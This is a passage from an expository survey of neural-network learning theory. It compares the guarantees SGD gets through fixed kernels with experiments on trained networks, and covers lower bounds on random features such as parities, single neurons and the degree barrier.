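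Daniely calls the degree of his polynomial bounds "rather large" and uses capacity to compare what the theorem guarantees with what the network can express. The capacity of a class of learning problems is the number of examples an algorithm needs to reach at most 10% error, with 90% probability, on every problem in the class. The functions that a two-layer ReLU network with $n$ hidden neurons and $n$ input coordinates can express have a capacity of order $n^2$, in line with its number of weights. The theorem guarantees that SGD learns a class of capacity only $n^{1/3}$. The exponent is $1/3$ because, at a fixed accuracy, the width bound lets $n$ neurons cover norms up to about $n^{1/6}$, and learning functions of norm $M$ takes about $M^2$ examples. Ignoring constants, $n = 1{,}000$ gives a guaranteed capacity of 10 and an expressible capacity of a million.

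The full $n^2$ is probably out of reach, because computational hardness results suggest that no efficient algorithm can learn everything a network can express. Daniely notes that nearly all classes known to be efficiently learnable are linear over some fixed set of features, or are contained in an efficiently learnable class of this kind. He therefore considers such classes a natural target for proofs about SGD, and challenges readers to find a class whose capacity grows faster than linearly in $n$ that SGD provably learns on this architecture.

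### Polynomials, formulas and continuous functions

For fully connected networks with random biases and at most logarithmic depth, SGD learns all constant-degree polynomials with polynomially bounded coefficients. The width and the number of steps are polynomial in the input dimension and in $1/\epsilon$. The networks include biases because the kernel space of a single ReLU layer without them contains no odd powers above the first.

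Several kinds of Boolean formula follow. A conjunction is true when every one of a list of conditions on individual bits holds. Take inputs of 100 bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and a conjunction of ten conditions $l_1, \dots, l_{10}$, also coded as $\pm 1$. The linear function

$$l_1 + l_2 + \dots + l_{10} - 9$$

equals 1 when all ten conditions hold and is at most $-1$ otherwise. For one ReLU layer its kernel norm is at most 48. Learning this conjunction to 90% accuracy with the kernel is guaranteed to take no more than about 230,000 examples. For SGD on all layers, the factor $M^6/\epsilon^4$ alone is about $10^{14}$ neurons. The guarantee is polynomial, but no real network comes near the sizes it requires.

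The same reasoning covers formulas that join conjunctions by "or", or "or" clauses by "and", as long as the number of clauses or the length of each clause is constant. Daniely observes that these classes are a considerable fraction of those known to be learnable in polynomial time by any method. Learnable classes not covered include parities, which are products of arbitrarily many bits, and decision lists, which are chains of if-then-else rules.

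With no limit on running time, SGD can learn any continuous function on the sphere to any accuracy, given a small enough learning rate and enough steps and neurons. Classical approximation theorems show only that suitable weights exist, not that SGD finds them. But the kernel norm needed to approximate a rough function can be very large, and the width grows with the sixth power of that norm.

### Proofs for two-layer networks

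Before Daniely's theorem, *Learning Polynomials with Neural Networks* (Andoni, Panigrahy and colleagues, 2014) used the readout's faster learning to prove that gradient descent on a two-layer network learns polynomials. Each step updates every neuron's readout weight, so the output changes at a speed proportional to the width, but each neuron's hidden weights change no faster in a wider network. With enough neurons, the readout fits the target before the hidden layer has changed much.

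Andoni and colleagues study a narrower setting than Daniely's. They analyse exact gradient descent on polynomial targets, with an exponential activation and inputs from a few standard distributions such as the Gaussian. If only the readout trains, about $d^{2k}/\epsilon^2$ neurons are enough to learn a polynomial of degree $k$ in $d$ variables. If both layers train, the sufficient width rises to $d^{6k}/\epsilon^3$, because the proof has to account for the movement of the hidden weights. Andoni and colleagues interpret their theorem as showing that training the hidden layer does no harm. By comparison, Daniely's bound grows roughly as $d^{3k}/\epsilon^4$, since the squared kernel norm of such a polynomial grows as $d^k$.

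Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, give a short version of Daniely's argument, with explicit constants, for two-layer networks. Their theorem compares SGD directly with readouts on the initial random features, without using the kernel. Suppose the activation has slope at most 1 and is at most 1 at zero, and the readout starts with length at most $1/\sqrt n$. With the hinge loss, $64M^6/\epsilon^4$ neurons and $4M^2/\epsilon^2$ steps are enough for SGD to come within $\epsilon$ of the best readout of length $M/\sqrt n$. For $M = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this means $6.4 \times 10^{11}$ neurons and 40,000 steps.

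The proof then uses Legendre polynomials, a standard family of orthogonal polynomials, to write any polynomial of bounded degree as an average of random features. This step requires a readout bound of at least $M = (12d)^{2k^2}$, so the width grows as $d^{12k^2}$. For a quadratic polynomial in 100 variables at $\epsilon = 0.1$, the width bound exceeds $10^{150}$ neurons even if all the other constants equal 1. Daniely's approach, which reads the norm off the kernel's power series, gives far smaller numbers.

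Some of the difficulty of learning high-degree polynomials is unavoidable for a broad class of algorithms. Vempala and Wilmes (2019), in *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, study statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages of chosen functions. This class includes gradient descent with slightly inexact gradients. They prove that such an algorithm needs $d^{\Omega(k)}$ queries to improve significantly on a constant prediction for polynomials of degree $k$, even for inputs spread evenly over the sphere, where about $k \log d$ examples contain enough information to identify the target.

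### Later bounds on the width

Later theorems reduced the required width, mostly by using the tangent kernel instead of the conjugate kernel. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) reports that Cao and Gu, who worked with the kernel of the last layer, still needed $1/\epsilon^{14}$ hidden units. Its own theorem requires a width that grows only with the logarithms of $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the number of examples $N$.

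They train the hidden weights of a two-layer ReLU network and keep the readout fixed at random signs. Their assumption is that the tangent kernel's features separate the two classes with a margin $\gamma$, which plays a role similar to $1/M$. A sufficient width is

$$n = \frac{65{,}536}{\gamma^8} \Big( \sqrt{2\ln(4N/\delta)} + \ln(4/\epsilon) \Big)^2 .$$

With 10,000 examples, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, reaching an average training loss of 0.1 takes about $5.5 \times 10^{14}$ neurons. Lowering the loss to 0.001 only slightly more than doubles this number, so the theorem removes most of the dependence on accuracy. The network is still very large because its width grows as the eighth power of $1/\gamma$. For random labels the margin can shrink to order $1/\sqrt N$, and the width then grows as $N^4$. Ji and Telgarsky prove that some polynomial dependence on $1/\gamma$ is necessary for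 the initial features to separate the classes.

The hidden neurons' weights barely move in this proof too. At the stated width, each neuron's weight vector moves at most $\gamma^2/16$, or about 0.0006 in the example, while its initial length is about 10 for inputs with 100 coordinates.

*Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization* (Daniely, 2019) reduced the required network size to a realistic level. Its theorem also covers two-layer networks, but the bound is on parameters instead of neurons. Up to logarithmic factors, $M^2/\epsilon^2$ parameters and the same number of gradient steps are enough to reach a loss within $\epsilon$ of the best function of norm at most $M$ in the relevant kernel's space. For $M = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 100 input coordinates, that is 10,000 parameters, or about 100 neurons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

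The saving comes from the tangent kernel having more features per neuron. A neuron gives the conjugate kernel one feature, $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, but through the derivatives with respect to its hidden weights it gives the tangent kernel $d$ features, the entries of $\sigma'(w \cdot x)\,x$. These $d$ features are as useful as $d$ separate ones only if the inputs spread out in all directions. The theorem therefore assumes that $\mathbb{E}[(u \cdot x)^2] \le R^2/d$ for every unit vector $u$, and the number of parameters grows with $R^2$. Inputs spread evenly over the sphere have $R = 1$, while inputs concentrated on a single point have $R = \sqrt d$.

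The unusual initialisation pairs neurons with identical hidden weights and readout weights $B$ and $-B$, so the output starts at zero. In the tangent kernel of this network, the conjugate kernel has a weight of only $1/B^2$ relative to the hidden weights' part, so its share vanishes for large $B$. A large $B$ also makes the training lazy, because it scales up the output. In this theorem, keeping the network small therefore means nearly freezing its features, and the kernel is no longer the conjugate kernel.

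The result answers the 2017 challenge for well-spread inputs. With $n$ neurons and $n$ input coordinates, it covers norms up to about $n$ at a fixed accuracy, which corresponds to a capacity of order $n^2$ up to logarithms. The same analysis shows that SGD can memorise $N$ random points with random labels using about $N$ parameters, whereas the best earlier theorems required about $N^2$. *Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets can Memorize Training Data Efficiently* (2019) also proves that memorisation is possible with only a constant factor more parameters than examples. Daniely left open whether his 2019 theorem extends to standard initialisation and to deeper networks.

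Theorists still use the tangent-kernel regime for such guarantees. *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks* (2026) derives convergence rates for two-layer networks from a rule for when to stop gradient descent, again by treating the network as a kernel method.

### A floor on what SGD learns

Daniely's 2017 theorem guarantees a minimum for what SGD learns, but it does not limit how much better SGD can do than the best function of norm $M$. A network trained with larger steps, for longer, or at a smaller width than the theorem requires may change its features and learn functions that the kernel cannot represent efficiently.

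Under the theorem's settings, however, SGD has little room to do better than the theorem guarantees. The readout's norm stays below about $M^2/(\epsilon\sqrt n)$ and the features hardly move, so at a width of $M^6/\epsilon^4$, ignoring constants that depend on the architecture, the output stays within about $\epsilon$ of a linear readout on the initial random features. A readout of that norm corresponds to a kernel norm of about $M^2/\epsilon$. For $M = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, SGD is guaranteed to match functions of norm 10 and might match some of norm 1,000, but the trained network remains close to a function in the kernel space.

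Yehudai and Shamir argue that if a proof relies on the features staying near their initial values, it can explain only the learning of functions that random features could already learn. They point out that gradient methods easily learn a single ReLU neuron on Gaussian inputs, but random features cannot approximate one efficiently when the neuron's weights are large.

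## How fixed kernels and random features do on real data

Daniely cites CIFAR-10 experiments from *Random Features for Compositional Kernels* in the kernel's favour. Daniely and colleagues trained nine small convolutional networks on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with random crops, flips and colour changes. Each network had two convolutional layers with 64 channels and a fully connected layer with 384 neurons. They compared each network with a linear classifier on a million random features drawn from the same skeleton. The best network reached 77.1% test accuracy and its kernel 72.9%. Across the nine architectures, the kernel was 3.3 to 5.3 percentage points behind the network. On a tenth, fully connected architecture, the kernel reached 60.0% and the network 55.1%.

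The networks that the kernel came close to were weak. *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (Shankar, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports 92.5% accuracy for a ResNet-32, a standard deeper network. Both kernels and trained networks have improved since 2017. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares the highest kernel accuracy as of 2023, 91.2%, with 96.0% for a trained network from the same family. The gap is still between 4 and 5 points, but the kernel now makes 2.2 times as many errors as the network, up from 1.2 times in 2017.

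### Exact kernels against trained networks

Lee, Bahri and colleagues found in 2017 that the Gaussian process of a fully connected network usually predicts better than the trained network. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018) made the same comparison for convolutional networks in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*. With pooling, the best trained network reached 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the kernel reached 77.4%. Without pooling, the kernel did better than networks that used a small learning rate and fitted every training image, but did worse than ReLU networks trained with a large learning rate.

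Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues varied such choices one at a time in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), training on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their fully connected network had three layers of 2,048 neurons. Their convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels, and the readout received either the outputs at every position or their average (global pooling). The table gives test accuracies in per cent. "Tuned" means a large learning rate, a penalty on the squared weights and early stopping.

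| Method | Fully connected | Convolutional, no pooling | Convolutional, global pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, small learning rate | 46.2 | 60.7 | 80.6 |
| Network, tuned | 55.4 | 77.5 | 82.4 |
| Network, tuned, with augmentation | 69.4 | 85.6 | 86.7 |
| Conjugate kernel | 58.6 | 66.7 | 78.0 |
| Conjugate kernel, whitened inputs | 59.7 | 69.4 | 83.5 |
| Conjugate kernel, whitened inputs, with augmentation | 62.4 | 73.2 | 84.8 |

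The plain kernel outperforms networks trained with a small learning rate on two of the three architectures. With tuning, the convolutional network without pooling outperforms its kernel, and with data augmentation the networks do better on all three.

Much of the fully connected kernel's lead comes from averaging. A trained network's predictions depend partly on its random initial weights, while the kernel's prediction is already an average over them. When Lee and colleagues averaged the outputs of 64 fully connected networks, each trained from different initial weights, accuracy rose to 58.1%, about the same as the kernel's. The same averaging gave the pooled convolutional architecture an accuracy of up to 85.2%, more than any of its kernels achieved.

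The tangent kernel did no better than the conjugate kernel, although it describes the training of every layer. With whitening and augmentation, it reached 61.5%, 70.5% and 83.7% on the three architectures, slightly less than the conjugate kernel each time, and it needed about twice the memory and computation. On these images, training the hidden layers in the lazy regime brought no benefit over training the readout alone, so the networks' advantage must come from something that neither kernel describes.

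### Architecture, preprocessing and augmentation

The kernel rows of the table also show how much accuracy comes from choices people make before training. Replacing the fully connected kernel with the convolutional one adds 8 points, though the depth changes too. Global pooling adds another 11, whitening 5 and augmentation 1.

Whitening rescales the images so that no few directions dominate. The regularised version, called ZCA, finds the principal directions of the training images and divides the component along each one by

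$$\sqrt{\lambda_i + \epsilon \bar\lambda},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance in that direction, $\bar\lambda$ is the average variance and $\epsilon$ is a constant to tune. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so most of the variance lies in broad areas of light and dark. These areas dominate the dot products from which the kernel starts. A trained network can correct for this in its first layer, but a fixed kernel cannot.

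The experiments of Shankar and colleagues fit this explanation. They built networks using only 3×3 convolutions, 2×2 average pooling and ReLUs. Without whitening, the accuracy of their five-layer kernel fell by 8.1 points, from 85.8% to 77.7%, while that of the trained five-layer network fell by only 2.0 points, from 89.8% to 87.8%. The whitening matrix is computed from the training images, so it adapts the features to the data, though without using the labels.

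With ten layers and whitening, the kernel reached 87.5% accuracy and the network 91.2%. An ordinary Gaussian kernel on the pixels reached 57.4%, so accuracy depends far more on the architecture than on whether a kernel is used. Depth seems to matter less, since Bietti's two-layer kernel reached 87.9%.

Adding mirror images to the training set raised the network's accuracy to 93.4%. A variant of the ten-layer kernel with a Gaussian dual activation reached 89.8%, but Lee and colleagues point out that its designers had tuned it on the test set, so this number may be slightly too high. The network reached 96.0% with random crops and cutout, which blanks out a random square of each image. Shankar and colleagues could not use these variations with the kernel, because a kernel method has to treat each one as another example, whereas a network receives a new variation of each image at every pass.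 With 100 variations per image, the kernel matrix has 10,000 times as many entries. Part of the gap in these early comparisons is therefore due to the amount of computation kernels require.

### Kernel regression on millions of images

Adlam and colleagues removed much of this handicap by spreading the computation over many machines. They used random crops, flips and changes of colour and contrast to expand the CIFAR-10 training set twentyfold, to a million images. The convolutional kernel without pooling rose to 81.3% accuracy, narrowing its gap to the augmented network in the table from 12.4 points to 4.3. The kernel's weaker augmentation had therefore caused about two thirds of the original gap. The fully connected kernel reached 64.1%, 5.3 points behind its network.

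The best pooled kernel reached the 91.2% mentioned above. The network that reached 96.0% also used cutout, which the kernel did not, so the gap is not due only to features. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10.1, a newer and harder set of test images, where the kernel reached 79.4% and the network 89.8%.

Adlam and colleagues measured how error falls with more data on CIFAR-5m, a set of images generated by a model trained on CIFAR-10. They use "neural kernels" to mean both conjugate and tangent kernels. Beyond the smallest training sets, the squared error fell as a power of the number of examples over four to five orders of magnitude. It fell faster for the convolutional kernels than for the fully connected one, and fastest with pooling. A fixed kernel can therefore keep improving steadily with data, so a power law in a network's error is not by itself evidence of feature learning.

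These are the accuracies on the original CIFAR-10 test images after training on CIFAR-5m:

| Kernel | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 2 million | 69.9% |
| Convolutional, 8 layers, no pooling | 5 million | 83.4% |
| Convolutional, 10 layers, pooling | 1.6 million | 89.1% |

A ResNet-18 trained on images from the same collection reached 89.0% accuracy. That figure comes from other researchers' work, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the pooled kernel can match a reasonable network without real augmentation.

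Computing the kernel matrix for CIFAR-10 on one graphics processor takes less than a minute for a Gaussian kernel and about 300 hours for the ten-layer convolutional kernel. For five million images, the matrix fills about 100 terabytes. Approximations that reduce the computation by relying on up to 50,000 of the examples were clearly less accurate than the full kernel on 1.6 million images. The $\sqrt N \log N$ rule of Rudi and Rosasco would suggest about 18,000 random features for that many examples. These approximations are of a different kind from random features, but their lower accuracy suggests that the rule's constants and its assumptions about the target may matter on photographs.

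On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes, the pooled kernel reached 44.7% accuracy. Published results without data augmentation were 43.1% for a ResNet-18 and 45.4% for a ConvMixer-16, another convolutional network. At the usual ImageNet resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, the pooled kernel takes 2,401 times as much computation per pair of images as on CIFAR-10, and Adlam and colleagues did not try it at that resolution.

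### Frozen random layers

Random layers can be useful even with few features. *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (Amid, Anil and colleagues, 2022) used the single outputs of 3,072 separate random networks as features. For wide networks, the kernel of these features is the conjugate kernel. A CIFAR-10 image also consists of 3,072 numbers, so the features had no more dimensions than the pixels.

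A linear classifier on these random features beat one on the pixels for every nonlinear architecture tested, from a two-layer network to a ResNet-200, and accuracy kept rising with more features. The best features came from a small convolutional network, and making the random networks larger or deeper did not reliably help. Networks trained without augmentation showed a similar pattern across architectures. For a ResNet-18, the random features were also best with the initialisation that practitioners prefer for training it.

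In experiments by Daniely and colleagues, the kernels also put the best two and the worst three of the ten architectures in the same order as the trained networks did. A good architecture evidently helps even before training, so the conjugate kernel is useful for choosing an architecture even where its predictions are worse than the trained network's.

Frozen layers also do surprisingly well in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) kept all the intermediate layers at their random initial weights and trained only the readout and the embeddings, which turn each input symbol into a vector. These models learned to do modular arithmetic and decimal addition, balance parentheses, and recall stored associations. They also learned some aspects of text generation.

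Such a transformer is not strictly a random-feature model, because its trained embeddings come before the frozen layers. Training therefore changes the function that each frozen neuron computes from the original symbols, so the conjugate kernel does not describe what these models learn. Their success shows how much a model can achieve with random layers when the embeddings before them are trained.

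### Where fixed kernels match or beat trained networks

Some of the kernels' wins disappear when the networks train better. On small random subsets of CIFAR-10, the convolutional kernel of Shankar and colleagues clearly beat a network with the same architecture. The network moved ahead once they added batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values during training and makes optimisation easier. On CIFAR-100, the kernel reached 65.3% accuracy and the network 64.7% without augmentation, but batch normalisation raised the network to 70.3%. Both reached 99.5% on MNIST, which is too easy to separate them.

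Kernels have traditionally done well on small tabular datasets, but a kernel derived from a network is not necessarily better on them than an older kernel. Shankar and colleagues found that the Gaussian kernel averaged 83.4% accuracy and the tangent kernel 83.2% on 90 such datasets, each with at most 5,000 examples. An earlier comparison, with less careful tuning of each method, had favoured the tangent kernel.

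The results on molecules and proteins are more impressive. Adlam and colleagues predicted how mutations affect a virus protein used in gene therapy, with datasets of 82,000 to 284,000 examples. Their convolutional kernel beat the best previously reported method on three of six ways of splitting the data into training and test sets, and lost on the other three. Its largest win was a rank correlation of 0.64 against 0.48. On a task with 350,000 training molecules, a kernel derived from a graph network had an average precision of 0.265, compared with 0.202 and 0.227 for two comparable trained graph networks and 0.301 for the best method at the time. Adlam and colleagues tuned the choice between the conjugate and the tangent kernel along with other settings.

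Learning features may also hurt fully connected networks on images. *Learning Sparse Features Can Lead to Overfitting in Neural Networks* (Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. Feature learning concentrates the neurons on a few input directions, which helps when the target depends on only a few directions but can make the learned function less smooth along the others. Smoothness matters for an image classifier because its output should hardly change when an image is slightly deformed. This explanation is compatible with the averaging result of Lee and colleagues, whose networks with a small learning rate stayed close to the lazy regime and so learned few features that could do harm.

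Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, use a much simpler model to work out when a fixed kernel is good enough. Their networks have no activation function, so the conjugate kernel is a scaled dot product of the inputs. They take one gradient step on all the layers and then fit a ridge regression with the updated kernel. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the updated kernel never beats a well-tuned ridge regression with the original kernel.

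The step can help if the inputs vary more in one direction and the target depends on that direction. With five times as many input coordinates as examples, and 11 times the usual variance in that direction, the theorem guarantees an advantage if the squared effect of the direction on the target is between about 0.13 and 0.48 times the variance of the label noise. The model is linear and the theory assumes very large dimensions, so these numbers do not apply to photographs. But the result confirms that feature learning improves predictions only if it matches some structure in the data.

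### From accuracy to mechanism

A low score may reflect slow optimisation rather than fixed features, as with the lazy network of Chizat and colleagues. Lee and colleagues trained a linearised network with global pooling for more than 10 million steps, and its accuracy was still below 90% on the training images and about 70% on the test images. Solving the regression exactly with the corresponding tangent kernel gave 77% on the test images.

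Low numerical precision can also limit a kernel's accuracy. With 32-bit arithmetic, rounding errors overwhelm the smallest eigenvalues of the pooled kernels at about 10,000 images, which makes the predictions less accurate. A fair test of these kernels on larger datasets needs 64-bit arithmetic.

A kernel and a network can reach the same accuracy with different functions, so a kernel's high score doesn't show that it behaves like the network. A more informative test is to change something the kernel ignores and see whether the network's performance changes. Novak and colleagues proved that, without pooling, a convolutional network has the same conjugate kernel whether it reuses its weights at every position or has separate weights for each. In their experiments, trained networks with shared weights did much better than those without when the training settings were good, so the trained networks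 were not behaving like their kernel.

Lee and colleagues found a matching difference when they shifted the test images. A very wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected network, so sharing weights gave it no advantage here. A narrower network, trained with a penalty on its weights, lost accuracy much more slowly. It had learned to use the shared weights in a way that no kernel fixed at initialisation can reproduce.

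## What no fixed set of features can learn efficiently

Experiments compare a trained network with particular kernels, and someone may always find a better kernel. Lower bounds are more general because they cover every set of features chosen before seeing the labels. Most of these bounds use a counting argument that takes only a few lines.

### Counting orthogonal targets

Suppose the target is one of $N$ functions $h_1, \dots, h_N$, each with mean square 1 over the inputs. Suppose also that they are orthogonal, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[h_i(x)h_j(x)] = 0$ whenever $i \neq j$. Take any $p$ features. The functions that a linear readout can form from them have an orthonormal basis $e_1, \dots, e_q$ with $q \le p$, and the best readout for $h_i$ captures a share $\sum_j \mathbb{E}[h_i e_j]^2$ of its mean square. Because the targets are orthogonal, the squared correlations of a single $e_j$ with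 all of them add up to at most 1. The average share is therefore

$$\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{q} \mathbb{E}[h_i e_j]^2 \;\le\; \frac{p}{N}.$$

A parity is the product of some subset of the input bits, each of which is $+1$ or $-1$. On uniformly random inputs, two different parities are orthogonal, because their product is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two subsets, which averages to zero. With 100 input bits, there are 75,287,520 parities of 5 bits. Because they are orthogonal, a fixed set needs about 38 million features to capture, on average, half of the mean square of these parities.

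This limit holds whether the features are the last layer of a deep random network, the gradients behind the tangent kernel or functions an expert designed by hand. The earlier bound on the norm of a product of coordinates, by contrast, relied on the symmetry of fully connected kernels. A convolutional kernel breaks this symmetry and can make parities of neighbouring bits easier to learn, but only by making other parities harder to learn.

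*Approximate is Good Enough* (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro, 2020) extends the argument to targets $h_1, \dots, h_N$ that are only nearly orthogonal. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of correlations $\mathbb{E}[h_i h_j]$. Reaching an expected squared error of at most $2\epsilon$ on every target requires at least $(1 - 2\epsilon/\lambda)N$ random features. For exactly orthogonal targets, $\lambda = 1$, so an error of $1/2$ requires at least $N/2$ features, as before.

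### Why infinite width does not help

A kernel method is limited by its number of training examples rather than its number of features, which can be infinite. The function it fits has the form $\sum_i c_i\,\kappa(x_i, x)$, which combines one function per training example. The inputs $x_i$ are uniformly random whichever parity labels them, so these functions are features chosen without knowledge of the target. With $n$ examples, the kernel method therefore captures at most a share $n/N$ on average. It needs about 38 million examples to capture half of a five-bit parity, however wide the network behind the kernel. Kamath and colleagues prove the general result for any loss and any rule for trading off the loss against the kernel norm.

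Far fewer examples contain enough information to identify the parity. Each random example rules out half of the wrong parities on average, so after 33 examples the expected number of wrong parities that still fit is below 0.01. Gaussian elimination, which treats each example as a linear equation modulo 2, can also find the right parity quickly, and it learns any parity of 100 bits from little more than 100 examples.

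The counting argument applies to squared error, but a classifier only has to get the sign right. The sign of the sum of five bits agrees with their parity on 22 of the 32 possible patterns. A linear classifier on the 100 raw bits can therefore predict the parity with 69% accuracy, although linear functions capture none of its mean square. According to Kamath and colleagues, proving a strong bound on classification error with the same technique would settle a long-standing question in circuit complexity.

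### Parities and gradient descent

Parities on uniform inputs are also hard for SGD, for much the same reason. With the squared loss, the gradient with respect to a weight depends on the target $h$ only through $\mathbb{E}[h(x)g(x)]$, where $g$ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. By the counting argument, the square of this expectation, averaged over the $N$ parities, is at most $\mathbb{E}[g(x)^2]/N$. For parities of five bits out of 100, the signal in a typical weight's gradient is about 8,700 times smaller than the scale of $g$, and sampling noise hides it unless the batch has about 75 million examples. Some weights receive a stronger signal, but not one strong enough to make long parities easy to learn.

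Specially built networks can learn parities efficiently by simulating Gaussian elimination. But as Barzilai (2026) notes in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, researchers strongly believe that ordinary networks with standard training learn parities about as inefficiently as fixed features do. The counting argument therefore isn't enough to separate trained networks from kernels, because a separation also requires explaining why the network succeeds.

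In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) obtained one by changing the inputs. In an example with five relevant bits out of 100, half of the inputs are uniformly random. In the other half, the relevant bits are either all $+1$ or all $-1$, and the remaining bits are random. Since five is odd, the parity in this second half equals the shared value of the relevant bits. Over all inputs, each relevant bit has a correlation of $\tfrac12$ with the label, and every other bit has a correlation of zero.

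This difference appears in the first gradient step, which raises the hidden weights on the relevant bits. A few ReLUs are then enough to compute the parity, because it depends only on the sum of the five bits, which takes six values.

Fixed features gain much less from the change. The counting bound still holds on the uniform half of the inputs, so a readout with far fewer than 75 million features misses almost all of a typical parity there. This depends on choosing the features before seeing even the unlabelled inputs, because the relevant bits are correlated with each other and the inputs alone would reveal which bits they are.

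Biased bits have a similar effect on gradient descent. Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, point out that parities become much easier to learn when the bits are independent but biased. If each bit is $+1$ three quarters of the time, a relevant bit has a covariance of 0.047 with the label of a five-bit parity, while the covariance for an irrelevant bit is still zero.

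In both cases, simple functions of the input already carry some information about the label before any training. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) proves that this is necessary under certain conditions, where gradient descent reaches a small error only if a related tangent-kernel method does at least slightly better than guessing.

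### A single neuron

Parities are unusual targets, but random features also struggle with functions that a network represents trivially, including linear ones. Suppose the target is the projection of a Gaussian input onto one direction in $d$ dimensions, and the features are projections onto random directions. Yehudai and Shamir show that with at most $d/2$ features, every readout almost certainly misses at least a quarter of the target's mean square, because a random subspace of half the dimensions is unlikely to contain the target direction.

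Their main theorem concerns one ReLU neuron, $\max(0, w^* \cdot x + b^*)$, on standard Gaussian inputs. The weight vector $w^*$ has length $d^3$ and the bias is at most about $6d^4$ in absolute value. If a combination $\sum_{i=1}^r u_i f_i(x)$ of random features comes within a mean squared error of $1/50$, then

$$r \cdot \max_i |u_i| \;\ge\; \frac{e^{cd}}{200\,d^4}$$

for a constant $c > 0$ that the theorem leaves unspecified. (The introduction to the paper gives the length as $d^2$, but the argument supports a length of order $d^3$.) Either the number of features or the size of the coefficients must be exponential in the dimension.

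The features can be almost anything whose mean square is not exponentially large, including deep random networks and the functions $\kappa(x_i, \cdot)$ of a kernel method. If the features start with a random linear layer that favours no direction, every direction of $w^*$ is equally hard to learn for a suitable bias. Otherwise, the theorem only guarantees that some direction is hard.

The proof builds a zigzag wave $\psi$ by adding up $6d^2 + 1$ ReLUs with evenly spaced biases and alternating signs. Any fixed function has an exponentially small squared correlation with the wave $\psi(w \cdot x)$, on average over the directions of weight vectors $w$ of length $d$. There are thus exponentially many nearly orthogonal waves, and no moderate set of features can capture a typical one. Since each wave is a sum of ReLU neurons, features that closely matched every neuron could also match the waves,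 so the features must fail on some neuron.

This bound still allows a small number of features with enormous coefficients. Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the condition on the coefficients was unnecessary, and Kamath and colleagues confirmed this with a version of the counting argument that compares the target with every linear combination of the features, whatever the coefficients. The number of features alone must therefore be exponential, and a kernel method needs exponentially many examples as well.

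The required accuracy is very high relative to the size of the target. For $d = 100$, a weight vector of length $d^3$ produces outputs of around a million, while a mean squared error of $1/50$ means a typical error of 0.14. A rough approximation needs far fewer features. For a neuron with no bias, polynomials of degree two capture 97.7% of the mean square with only 5,151 coefficients in 100 dimensions. Polynomials of degree four capture 99.1% but have 4.6 million coefficients.

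In *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021) studied how many random ReLUs are needed to approximate functions on a $d$-dimensional cube with slope at most $L$ to a root-mean-square error of $\epsilon$. If $L/\epsilon$ stays bounded, a number polynomial in $d$ is enough, although the exponent grows as $(L/\epsilon)^2$. Once $L/\epsilon$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$, some functions require exponentially many. Yehudai and Shamir's neuron is well within the exponential range, with a ratio of order $d^3$, but random features can handle a neuron with a gentle slope and a moderate error. The lower bound therefore applies to steep neurons or high precision, which is consistent with a ReLU neuron having infinite norm in its own layer's kernel space.

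The separation is complete only if gradient descent can learn the hard neuron. Most theorems on learning single neurons leave out the bias, which may be large for the hard neuron, but Yehudai and Shamir do not think this is a real obstacle.

### The degree barrier

The jump from 5,151 to 4.6 million is part of a general pattern. In 100 dimensions, there are 171,600 orthogonal spherical harmonics of degree three and about 4.4 million of degree four. By the counting argument, capturing half of a typical harmonic takes about 86,000 features for degree three and 2.2 million for degree four.

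Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved a precise version of this pattern in *Linearized Two-Layers Neural Networks in High Dimension*. For inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, a random-feature model with well above $d^\ell$ but well below $d^{\ell+1}$ random neurons learns only the best degree-$\ell$ polynomial approximation to the target, even with unlimited data. With the same number of neurons, the tangent kernel's features reach degree $\ell+1$ because each neuron supplies $d$ features. With unlimited neurons, the number of examples limits learning instead, as in Misiakiewicz and Mei's theorem for inputs made of random signs.

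The barrier assumes that the inputs vary equally in all directions. In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020), Ghorbani and colleagues let the inputs vary more strongly in a few directions and let the target depend only on those. A smaller effective dimension then replaces $d$ in the barrier. It is roughly the number of strong directions or $d$ divided by the ratio of strong to weak variance, whichever is larger. If 10 of 1,000 dimensions have 50 times the variance of the others, the effective dimension is 20, so a cubic target takes on the order of 8,000 examples instead of a billion, ignoring constants.

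This helps to explain why kernels do so well on handwritten digits, if the labels depend on the few directions in which images vary most. On CIFAR-10, though, whitening improved a kernel, when by this account it should have made it worse. The weaker directions must therefore matter there too.

### A residual network against every kernel

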